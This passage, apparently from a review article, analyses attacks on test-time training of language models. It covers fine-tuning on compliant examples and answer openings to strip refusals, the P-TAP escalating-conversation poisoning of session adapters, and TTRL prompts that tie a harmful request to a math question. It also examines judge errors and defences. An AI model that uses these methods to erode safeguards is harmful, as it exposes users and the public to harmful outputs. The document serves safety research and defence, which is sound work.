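| 2 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Best step count for each model | 17.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

The bottom row contains the headline figures of 17%, 95% and 93%. Antonelli and colleagues took each model's highest result across the four step counts, then averaged those results. Choosing the highest result makes little difference for the examples and the openings, because a fixed five steps gives almost the same figures.

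Attacks on larger models took more steps but still worked. With five examples, ASR@10 for Llama3 70B was 10% after one step and 94% after five steps. Qwen3-32B reached 78% with examples and 96% with an opening. Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the settings for either model, so these figures may be too low. The share of individual answers that were harmful was lower, at 57% for Llama3 70B after five steps on the examples.

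The attacker's examples don't need to be on the same subject as the request, so the update seems to weaken refusal in general. In one test, all five examples came from a single category, such as cybercrime or harassment, and the requests came from every category. Almost every pairing of categories gave an ASR@10 above 85%, averaged over four models. Examples about misinformation were the least effective.

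Training on examples also strengthens attacks that work through the prompt. With the weights fixed, a known adversarial prompt succeeded against Llama3 8B on 68% of requests. After one training step on the examples, it succeeded on 72%, while plain requests still succeeded no more than 4% of the time. After five steps, every version of the prompt succeeded almost every time.

Two other sets of requests gave similar results. On the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, the best-step averages were 86% for examples and 89% for openings. On 48 requests about illegal drugs and chemical, biological and other weapons, the averages were 96% and 97%. The second set is a less informative test of the attack, because two of the models had answered more than 80% of those requests at least once in ten tries before any update.

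### The test on a commercial fine-tuning service

No provider offered a dedicated test-time training service, so Antonelli and colleagues used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab, which operates Tinker, runs the computation, while customers supply the training data, the loss function and the training loop. The table gives ASR@10 for two models.

| Model | Training text | 5 steps | 10 steps |
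|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt alone | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Five examples | 56% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer opening | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt alone | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Five examples | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Answer opening | 88% | 98% |

With fewer than five steps the attacks failed. At Tinker's published prices, each attack cost Antonelli and colleagues less than two dollars.

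They do not explain why the attack with examples almost stopped working on Qwen3-8B after ten steps. On Tinker, they used a single learning rate throughout, four times the rate they had used for ten steps on their own machines. The longer training may have made the model's answers incoherent, in which case the coherence check would have rejected them.

The Tinker result is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-OSS 120B has public weights and anyone with enough hardware can remove its refusals without Tinker. OpenAI warned at the model's release, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that determined attackers could fine-tune it to bypass refusals. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model adversarially and concluded that even then it did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risks. Antonelli and colleagues show that attackers can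 remove the refusals cheaply and without their own hardware.

Tinker also differs from a chat service that trains on whatever it receives without telling users. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers are responsible for the data they upload, and the company may monitor their use but is not required to. Of the three attacks, training on the prompt alone is the most similar to what would happen on such a chat service, and it never succeeded on Tinker.

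### Training on the prompt alone

The rise in ASR@10 with LoRA from 4% to 17% was not uniform across models. Antonelli and colleagues conclude from the rise that test-time training is enough by itself to erode safety, without any harmful data. If that were right, ordinary use of a model that trains on its prompts would be risky even with no attacker.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
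|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

Four of the seven models became clearly more compliant at some step count. Gemma 7B became slightly less compliant at every step count, although a single step that updated all its weights, without LoRA, raised its compliance rate from 10% to 18%.

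The 17% depends heavily on taking the best step count. No single step count gives an average above 12.9%, and ten steps gives 5.7%, barely more than no update. Part of the 17% is also luck, because the updated models had four chances to score high and the original models had one. If the updates had no effect and every request carried the same independent risk, picking the best of four runs would raise an average of 4% to about 7%. That is well below 17%, and the 12.9% after one step involves no such choice, so luck can't explain the whole increase.

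The size of the steps probably matters more than their number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the learning rate and the constant that multiplies the adapter's output were both four times as large in the one-step setting as in the ten-step setting, so the single step could change the model's behaviour about 16 times as much as one of the ten. Each of the four models that became clearly more compliant was most compliant at the setting with the largest steps by this measure. A provider that takes small steps might see little of the effect.

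The two largest models hardly changed on these requests, though the same settings overcame their refusals when the training text included compliant openings. However, on the 48 weapons and drugs requests, the number that Qwen3-32B answered at least once in ten tries rose from 5 to as many as 12.

The effect was also larger after one step than after ten on the other request sets. On JailbreakBench, average ASR@10 rose from 4.7% to 19.6% after one step and was 8.6% after ten. On the weapons and drugs requests, it rose from 30% to 46% after one step but was 26% after ten, lower than with no update. Qwen3-8B's ASR@10 on those requests rose from 19% to 85% after one step and fell to zero after five.

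The first-order rule does not determine whether training on a request favours a harmful answer or a refusal, so a change in either direction is consistent with it.

An independent study by Feng and colleagues included a similar test as a control. A user sent the same harmful request twelve times in a conversation, and the service took a training step on it after each of the first eleven. Compared with the same conversation without updates, ASR@10 changed by at most two points on three models and rose from 4% to 26% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The result again depended on the model, although the setting differed slightly because the earlier requests and replies stayed in the context.

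Antonelli and colleagues' results don't establish that updating by itself erodes safety, because every prompt they call clean is a harmful request, though without adversarial wording. Testing the broader claim would require training on harmless text and then asking for something harmful. Feng and colleagues came closer to that test when their service trained on unrelated, harmless instructions during an adversarial conversation. The change in ASR@10 ranged from −11 to +9 points across four models, with no consistent direction.

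One result weakly suggests that these updates make models less likely to refuse in general. When Antonelli and colleagues trained the seven models only on harmless JailbreakBench prompts, refusals of those prompts fell from an average of 14.6% to 9.7% after two LoRA steps. But refusing fewer harmless prompts can be an improvement, and the test does not show whether the models also became more likely to answer harmful requests. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a large update on a harmful request makes some models, mostly small ones, more likely to answer it.

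### Broken answers that fool the judge

Training hard on one short text can damage a model. Some of the updated models repeated the opening they had learned and then stopped. Others repeated a phrase endlessly, wrote gibberish, or listed numbered steps with unfilled placeholders. Such answers are useless to an attacker, but many begin by agreeing to the request, and automated judges tend to label those harmful. Llama3 70B, the harm judge in these experiments, made this mistake despite instructions to treat agreement without harmful content as safe.

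To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues took 300 answers that people had already labelled for JailbreakBench. The judge's labels matched the human labels for 91% of these answers. They then added 50 broken answers from their own experiments. The judge labelled all 50 harmful, which lowered its accuracy to 78%.

This 13-point drop is a fall in the judges' accuracy on a test set built for the paper, although the paper describes it as the amount by which standard judges can overestimate attack success. The size of the drop depends on how many broken answers the set contains. With 100 of them, all misjudged, it would have been about 23 points. The published success rates all include the correction, so it is unknown how much standard judges would overestimate the success of the attacks themselves.

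The correction adds a second check for whether an answer is coherent and has real content, regardless of whether it is harmful. A simple filter for repetition, copied prompts and similar faults caught 45 of the 50 broken answers and missed the five with unfilled placeholders. A language model used for the same check caught all 50, but it also rejected some genuine harmful answers that the benchmark had cut off at 150 tokens. Instructing the model to ignore these cutoffs fixed this and brought overall accuracy to 92.3%.

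The judge still made ordinary errors, labelling 21 of the original 300 answers harmful when people had not. ASR@10 is sensitive to such errors because a request counts as answered if even one of its ten answers is wrongly labelled harmful. This hardly matters for attacks that succeed almost every time, but in the prompt-alone results a change of two or four points means only one or two requests out of 50.

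Broken answers may also distort the tests on harmless requests. Antonelli and colleagues report that refusals of such requests consistently fall with more training, but their figures sometimes rise. After one LoRA step in the attack with examples, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 13% to 61%, and after five it fell below 1%. Llama3 8B refused 58% of the time after five steps, up from 30%, although at the same setting 62% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. Training that makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests should not make it refuse harmless ones more often. One possible explanation is that the refusal judge counted empty or broken answers as refusals, since Antonelli and colleagues describe the coherence check only for attack success.

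### What a reset protects

An episodic reset protects other users completely. It also protects later requests sent by the same attacker, unless the attacker supplies the training text again. It does not protect the answer the model is currently writing, because the reset happens only after the last token.

Who is harmed depends on who wrote the training text. A customer who supplies the examples gets the harmful answer they wanted. If an attacker could achieve the same effect by writing a document, a user who asked about it would receive the altered answer, and discarding the update afterwards would not protect them. Antonelli and colleagues tested only attackers who also make the request.

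Even with resets, safety tests on the original weights are not enough. If a service updates the model before every answer, users never receive an answer from the weights the developer tested. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue that black-box tests, which examine only a model's responses, cannot guarantee how it will behave after an update. To protect the current answer, a provider has to screen the text before training on it, examine the changed weights before the model replies, or check the answer before the user sees it. Antonelli and colleagues propose a perplexity-based detector that examines the changed weights.

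## Attacks on updates that last through a conversation

An episodic reset discards what the model has just learned from its user, but some research systems keep these updates for longer. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's feedback as a reward and adjusts a small set of weights during the conversation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trains a deployed agent on its own experience behind an ordinary chat interface.

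A lasting update lets an attacker change the weights with one message and use the change in a later one. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker overcome a model's safety training, using an attack they call progressive test-time adaptation poisoning, or P-TAP.

### The service and the attack

After answering each query, their chat service takes one TLM step on that query alone, without the earlier conversation. It deletes the adapter when the session ends.

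The attacker has access only to a chat window. They know that the service learns during a session but not how, and they cannot see the weights or write the model's side of the conversation.

In each session the attacker sends twelve queries on one topic. The first is harmless, each later one goes slightly further, and the twelfth is the harmful request. The service trains on the first eleven but not on the twelfth, because that training step would come after the answer the attacker wants. In the prompt-only attack of Antonelli and colleagues, by contrast, the model trained on the harmful request before answering it.

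The gradual escalation comes from *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), an attack on models with fixed weights. That attack adjusts its queries when the model refuses. Feng and colleagues instead had another language model write all twelve queries in advance and never changed them, so they could repeat a session with exactly the same text. An attacker who adjusted the queries after refusals might do better.

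### The same queries with updates on and off

An escalating conversation can lead a model to give a harmful answer even if its weights never change. A high success rate would therefore be weak evidence that training contributed. To separate the effect of the updates from that of the conversation, Feng and colleagues ran every sequence twice with the same queries and other settings, once with updates on and once with them off.

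They wrote 100 sequences, each leading to a different harmful request from JailbreakBench, and tested four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the single answer in the table, the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Single answer, updates off | Single answer, updates on | ASR@10, updates off | ASR@10, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
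| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| Average | 34.25% | 47.25% | 43.75% | 66% |

Updates added 13 points to the success rate of single answers and 22.25 points to ASR@10. Each figure comes from one session per request, so the ten-point gain on Gemma reflects only ten requests and could partly be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains on all four models and both measures.

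On the two Qwen models, the conversation alone succeeded at least half the time. On Llama and Gemma, updates more than doubled ASR@10 and changed the pattern of harmful answers. With updates off, Llama gave harmful answers to 20 requests, on about 72% of tries. With updates on, it gave them to 51 requests, on about 54% of tries. At least 31 of those 51 requests had received no harmful answer in ten tries with updates off.

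Feng and colleagues checked their automated judge against 200 answers they had labelled by hand. It agreed with 96% of the labels, missed no harmful answer and wrongly flagged eight harmless ones. The twelve other judges they tried agreed with 67% to 94% of the labels. Wrong flags raise the success rates in both runs, so they should affect the gap between the runs less than they affect the rates themselves.

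### How strongly the service trains

The service adapts to its users much faster than TLM, the method it builds on. When Hu and colleagues ran TLM online, it updated the weights once per hundred inputs, so a twelve-query conversation would have ended before the first update. The service of Feng and colleagues also multiplies the adapter's output by 64, whereas many LoRA set-ups use a multiplier of one or two. In the experiments with episodic resets, the size of the steps appeared to matter more than their number, so a provider that takes smaller steps might see a smaller effect.

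The paper's test of TLM's filter doesn't address this, because the filter let nearly all the attack queries through. The filter removes text that the model already predicts well, and the main experiments turned it off. Turning it back on changed the success rates by at most four points, and at most 2% of any model's attack queries fell below its threshold.

Turning the filter on also divides the weight of every remaining query by about 20, because TLM's formula divides by the threshold. The update steps still stayed about the same size, because the service uses a version of the Adam optimizer, whose scaling cancels any constant factor. Feng and colleagues report no runs with a lower learning rate or a smaller multiplier.

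### Which training text causes the increase

Updates might weaken a model's refusals regardless of what text it trains on. To test this, Feng and colleagues let the model answer the same escalating queries but trained it on other text after each answer. They tried three kinds of text: harmless queries on the same topic, escalating queries aimed at a harmful request from another category, and harmless instructions on unrelated subjects. The table shows ASR@10.

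| Training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% | 43.75% |
| The attack queries | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% | 66% |
| Same topic, harmless | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% | 43.5% |
| Other topic, harmful | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% | 48.25% |
| Other topic, harmless | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% | 43.5% |

Training on either kind of harmless text did not change ASR@10 on average. Training on harmful text about another topic raised it by 4.5 points, but the share of individual answers that were harmful hardly changed on three models and fell by half on Gemma. Only harmful text on the topic of the final request produced the large increase.

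By contrast, Antonelli and colleagues found that training on examples from one category of harm weakened refusals in nearly all the others. This is probably because their examples included the opening of a compliant reply, and such openings are similar whatever the request. A bare query contains no reply, so the model has no such opening to carry over to another topic.

The comparison's one weakness is that the attack queries were also in the conversation, while the replacement texts were not. The model may respond differently after training on text that is still in its context, regardless of what the text is about.

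If the training text has to be openly harmful and on topic, a provider has a good chance of spotting it. A filter on incoming queries flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, but a detector for weight changes missed every successful attack.

### The adapter and the conversation history

Switching updates on changes the weights that produce the final answer. It also changes the conversation history, because the model writes its earlier replies with a partly trained adapter. Feng and colleagues separated the two effects on Qwen3-8B by combining the history from one run with the adapter from the other. They also sent the final request without the history. Each cell gives the success rate for single answers, then ASR@10.

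| Conversation history | Original weights | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| From the run without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the run with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

The trained adapter made harmful answers more common with either history, but most of the increase in ASR@10 came from the conversation history. Giving the original weights the conversation from the run with updates raised ASR@10 from 67% to 80%, and adding the adapter raised it only to 85%. Resetting the weights just before the final answer would therefore have removed only a small part of the increase, because the earlier replies would have stayed in the context.

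The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the weights themselves changed. With no conversation in the context, the adapter alone raised ASR@10 from 5% to 35%. This also reduces the concern about the replacement texts, since nothing the model had trained on was still in its context.

The change was mostly limited to each session's own final request. Feng and colleagues tested each session's adapter on the final requests of the other 99 sessions, again with no history. Single answers succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 8% on the session's own request and 1% with the original weights. They don't report ASR@10 for the other requests, but it is probably higher than 2.1%, given how much ten tries raised the figure for the adapter's own request.

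### Other multi-turn attacks

Feng and colleagues repeated the on-off comparison with two other attacks that spread over several messages. One works by analogy and includes no harmful content before the last query. With updates on, its ASR@10 rose by four points on Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed on Qwen3-8B and Llama, and fell by 16 points on Gemma. The other, ActorBreaker, works toward its target through innocent-looking questions about a related person or thing. Updates changed its success by at most 2.5 points on any model or measure.

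These results fit the finding that the training text has to be harmful, but they are not a clean test of it because both attacks used five messages, which gave the service four training steps instead of eleven. The queries in the analogy attack also repeated much the same instruction. Their typical perplexity had fallen from 22–49 to 4–8 by the fourth update, so the model was mostly learning the wording of that instruction.

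With the weights fixed, the analogy attack reached an ASR@10 of 49% on Llama and 64% on Gemma. P-TAP reached 51% and 43% with updates on. An attacker who wanted harmful answers could therefore have done about as well on Llama, and better on Gemma, without test-time training. The updates add risk for a given sequence of queries, but both models were already vulnerable without them.

### The order of the queries

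Under the first-order rule, the order of the queries should have little effect on the training, though it may greatly affect the conversation. Feng and colleagues rearranged the first eleven queries and kept the final request last. The table gives ASR@10, averaged over the four models.

| First eleven queries | Updates off | Updates on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 43.75% | 66% | 22.25 points |
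| Shuffled | 27.25% | 46.25% | 19 points |
| Reversed | 17.5% | 26.75% | 9.25 points |
| Final request repeated | 12% | 18.5% | 6.5 points |

Shuffling the queries made the attack much weaker but reduced the gain from updates by only about three points. Gradual escalation seems to matter mainly through the conversation the model reads, while the effect of training depends more on which queries the service trains on than on their order.

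Reversing the order cut the gain by more than half. The model then trains on the harmless queries last, which may partly undo the earlier steps. It also receives the most harmful queries first, when it is likely to refuse them, and the refusals stay in the conversation. Swapping histories and adapters between the reversed runs, as in the test on Qwen3-8B, would show which explanation is right.

Nearly all of the gain from repeating the final request came from Llama, so an attacker cannot rely on simply asking again.

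### Larger models, documents and later sessions

All four models are small by current standards. Larger models might resist P-TAP, since the two largest models that Antonelli and colleagues trained on the prompt alone hardly changed in the main test. But those models were trained for only a few steps on one request, rather than eleven on a series of related queries.

An attacker might also reach the adapter through a document. The service trains on a user's whole message, so a web page pasted into the chat would become training text. An attacker could reach an agent's adapter more directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, update an agent's adapter after every fifth step of a task and discard it when the task ends. In one version, they train it on the latest observation, which is whatever the environment returned. If the agent browses the web, that could be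 a stranger's page.

Providers have some reason to adopt such a design. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, training on observations raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 50.7% to 55.5%. Wang and colleagues got this gain only when they gave less weight to phrases that had appeared in earlier updates. This weighting keeps a stuck agent from reinforcing its own loops, but new phrases keep their full weight, including any written by an attacker.

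Neither group tested a poisoned document. An attacker who wrote one would face a harder task than the P-TAP attacker, who chooses both the training text and the final request. A user who asks for a summary of a page is not trying to get past a refusal, so the attacker would have to guess the topic of an ordinary question in advance and change the model's answer.

P-TAP's effect on the weights ends when the service deletes the adapter, but other systems keep their adapters. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) carry one adapter through a series of tasks in the same environment, such as a code repository. Keeping past attempts in the context raised their agent's success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and training the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. On a different task, though, Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates carried over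 to new situations better than examples in the context did.

The 2.1% success rate on other requests suggests that if a service kept a P-TAP adapter for later sessions, most of the harm would occur in conversations about the same topic. That estimate is based on one attacker and eleven training steps. Feng and colleagues did not test an adapter after many such sessions on different topics.

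## Updates rewarded by the model's own majority answer

In the attacks on language models described so far, the service trained on text that someone else wrote. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead trains a model on its own answers. An attacker who can only submit prompts can't write the training targets, unlike the attackers in the experiments with supplied answers. But by choosing the prompts, the attacker can choose which of the model's tendencies the training strengthens.

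### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL* for questions that have a short final answer but no answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each question, with some randomness. Software extracts the final answer from each one, and the most common becomes the pseudo-label y*. Every answer yᵢ then earns a reward for agreeing with it:

R(yᵢ) = 1 if ans(yᵢ) = y*, and 0 otherwise

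The software keeps 32 of the answers for training and compares each one's reward with the average for the question:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

A gradient step makes answers with a positive score A more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. The process goes through the whole set of questions many times without resetting the weights, so training on one question can change the answers to all the others.

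TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%, even though only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received zero reward. As a result, 92% of the rewards were correct.

A harmful request has no correct final answer, but the software still takes a majority vote among the model's answers. For example, the model might respond to a harmful request five times, with all its refusals ending in the same words.

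| Five sampled answers | Winning label | Score of each refusal | Score of each harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 refusals, 2 harmful answers | Refusal | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 2 refusals, 3 harmful answers with the same ending | Harmful answer | −1.22 | +0.82 |
| 2 refusals, 3 harmful answers with different endings | Refusal | +1.22 | −0.82 |

In the last row refusals are a minority and still win, because the "majority" answer only has to be the most common one.

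Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push when the model samples three answers and there are only two possible labels. If p is the probability of a refusal, the log-odds of refusing change in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training strengthens whichever response is already more common. If no two harmful answers share a label, and the software breaks ties at random, the push becomes p²(1 − p)(4 − p)/3, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. At a refusal probability of 20%, the push is −0.096 in the first case and +0.041 in the second. So whether training makes this model safer or more harmful depends on how the software reads the end of an answer.

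### Harmful prompts among mathematics questions

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested TTRL on a mixed stream of prompts in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026). They used five Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For every ten questions, they added six harmful prompts from one of three collections of attacks. One collection, the Llama artifacts, was tuned specifically to break Llama-3-8B.

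Training on the mathematics alone for 250 steps changed the attack success rate by at most six points in 14 of 15 comparisons. The table shows the results of adding other prompts to the mathematics. The first three columns give the success rate on held-out prompts from the added collection, before and after training. The last column gives the success rate on JailbreakV-28k when the added prompts were about 50 harmless instructions. The rates are based on single answers, so they are not comparable with ASR@10.

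| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

Harmful prompts made the models safer in 13 of the 15 cases. The one clear exception was Qwen-1.5B on the Llama artifacts, where its compliance rose from 82% of the prompts to 94%.

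Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already does. That fits most of the table, but not the two other models that started out mostly compliant. Qwen-0.5B's compliance fell from 74% of the artifacts to none, and Llama-8B's barely changed.

The paper's explanation for the larger safety gains is stronger. The software took the last token of each answer as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while the endings of harmful answers vary, so refusals can win the vote even when they are outnumbered. The scoring then favors them further. If six of 64 answers are refusals and they win, each refusal scores about +3.1. This would explain Qwen-0.5B's result if the model still refused some of the time. It would not explain why Qwen-1.5B went the other way on the same prompts, unless its harmful answers had more uniform endings. The paper gives no figures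 for that.

In some preliminary runs, Khattar and colleagues gave every answer without a number the same empty label. In these runs, the safety gain for Qwen-1.5B grew with the share of harmful prompts, but the pattern did not hold for every model and attack. One possible reason for the gain is that harmful instructions, unlike refusals, often contain numbered steps, so the empty label would still favour refusals.

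The smaller changes in the table call for some caution because the untrained models' rates vary between the paper's experiments. Untrained Llama-1B complied with 18% of the artifacts in this experiment and 0% in the one with mathematics alone, and untrained Qwen-1.5B with 82% and 76%. An increase of 12 points is similar in size to these differences. For Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, training on mathematics alone had cut the rate from 35% to 5%, so the fall to 16% can't be attributed to the harmful prompts.

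### Why harmless instructions raised the risk

Adding harmless instructions increased attack success on all five models, by 2 to 16 points. An operator could cause this increase without any attacker by running TTRL on ordinary mixed traffic.

Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the model for following instructions makes it more likely to follow harmful ones. They cite earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the scores are relative. If all the sampled answers to a harmless instruction comply, the rewards favour some over others depending on the last token, so the model isn't rewarded for complying.

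By contrast, training on harmless queries did not raise attack success on average in Feng and colleagues' chat service. That service trained on users' queries, while TTRL trains on the model's replies, which may be why only TTRL made models more likely to comply. The experiments also differ in length, since one ran for eleven steps and the other for several hundred.

### The loss of mathematical ability

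Every one of these mixtures also reduced the benefit of TTRL for mathematics. The table gives accuracy on the AMC questions.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmful prompts (three collections) | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% | 6.2% |
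| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% | 9.5% |

When harmful prompts were mixed into the training data, the Qwen models still became more accurate than they were before training, but the Llama models ended up less accurate in eight of nine runs.

A small part of the drop in accuracy may come from less training on mathematics. Khattar and colleagues extended the mixed runs from 250 to 350 steps to keep the amount of mathematics the same, but with six added prompts for every ten questions, they needed 400 steps. The figures also vary between versions of the paper. For Qwen-1.5B with the three collections, the January workshop version, by Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), gives 29.6%, 35.5% and 32.5%, while the March version gives 35.0%, 32.3% and 36.0%. Neither the shortfall in training nor the variation between versions could explain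 an accuracy of zero.

Judging from the training logs, a better explanation is that the models had begun to reuse the same phrases whatever the question. Llama-1B often called a question a classic problem and answered 0, and Llama-8B opened many solutions with nearly identical words. Samples that follow the same template can easily form a majority, since they will agree with each other whether or not they are right.

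Ding's theory describes how a habit of this kind can spread. In the model, each question i has its own parameter and also depends on a shared one, with strength λ. If F is the push from the vote and N the number of questions, the log-odds zᵢ of giving one of two answers change at the rate

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions)

The pushes from different prompts largely cancel in the average when the prompts favour different answers, but they add up when the prompts all lead to the same refusal. If 50 prompts push equally hard and the rest do not push at all, the shared term is 50λ² times as large as each prompt's own term, so the two are about equal even when the connection is weak (λ = 0.14). The shared term also acts on the mathematics questions. Ding did not study harmful prompts, so this extends the theory, but it fits both the safety gains on held-out prompts and the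 stock answers to mathematics questions.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training with majority rewards stayed stable with up to 128 problems, while with 512 or more the reward kept rising as the answers got worse. It calls test-time training "a safe and practical application" of such rewards. It also found that training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved accuracy on other tests. But all its prompts were mathematics problems. The mixtures used by Khattar and colleagues were also small, at roughly 130 prompts, yet some of them ruined the model. The mix of prompts in the stream therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

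### Tying a harmful request to a mathematics question

Plain harmful prompts are a poor attack on TTRL because they usually make the model safer. Khattar and colleagues therefore combined a harmful request and a mathematics question in one prompt, so that a single reward covered both answers.

They trained Llama-8B on prompts of this kind built from the Llama artifacts and tested it on JailbreakV-28k. The attack success rate rose from about 1% to 45%, and the model's accuracy in mathematics fell to 3.3%, about half its level before any training. For Qwen-1.5B, according to the workshop version, attack success rose from 23% to nearly 35% and accuracy fell to 19.1%, also below the untrained model's.

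This works better because the mathematics answer gives the harmful responses a common ending for the vote to count, which they lacked before. A flat refusal contains no number, so it loses the vote. But a model that refuses the harmful part and still solves the problem should get the same reward as one that complies with both, so the attack depends on the model seldom responding that way.

The effect also depends on which harmful requests are used. When Khattar and colleagues built the tied prompts for Llama-8B from JailbreakV-28k instead, attack success rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its starting level. Tied prompts made from the Llama artifacts did not make Qwen-1.5B more harmful, although it complied with most of the artifacts when they were given on their own. Mathematical accuracy did not improve in either case. An attacker would therefore find it easier to stop the training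 from improving accuracy than to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

### The numeric filter

Khattar and colleagues tried a defence that gives every answer to a prompt a reward of zero if the winning label is not a number. All the scores are then zero too, so the prompt has no effect on the weights.

The filter worked against plain harmful prompts on Qwen-0.5B, the only model for which this test is reported. The model stopped learning from the refusals, so its mathematical accuracy no longer suffered and it no longer became safer. Against tied prompts, the filter failed on both Qwen models because the winning label was a number, as the filter requires, and the harmful text came before it. The filter checks the form of the final answer, while the gradient step raises the probability of the whole response. The filter would also be useless for a service whose ordinary answers are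 not numbers.

### Later work on stabilizing the vote

Since then, most research has dealt with votes that go wrong without an attacker. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first and became less so, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. Average accuracy can rise despite these losses. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on one set of 500 problems, though it got worse on more than half of them. Once a wrong answer had become the lasting majority, accuracy on that problem rarely recovered.

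Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often each problem's winning answer changes. It reduces rewards while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with a sizeable share of the vote, and skips some updates once the vote on a contested problem has settled. It cut the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. They did not test harmful prompts, where rewarding minority answers could backfire because the minority answer is the harmful one when a model usually refuses.

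Taking more votes does not help either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance in the sample from errors due to the model's own preference, and more samples reduce only the first kind. If a model refuses 40% of the time and its harmful answers all share a label, refusal wins the majority vote about 35% of the time with three samples but only about 5% of the time with 64. The paper's method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 reasoning tests, but it treats a lopsided vote as reliable even when the winning answer is wrong.

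Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem of untrusted input in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*. Their model rewrites a garbled programming request, takes the pseudo-label from its answers to the cleaned version, and then trains on its answers to the original. This separates the text that sets the target from the text the model trains on. They tested the method on typos and paraphrases, but nobody appears to have tested it on text planted by an attacker.

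Checks from outside the model help more. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a method that accepts a majority answer only if it passes a formal proof check. The method scored 35.40 on average, almost as high as the 35.56 from training with the true answers. In another study, adding correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse if researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they picked them at random.

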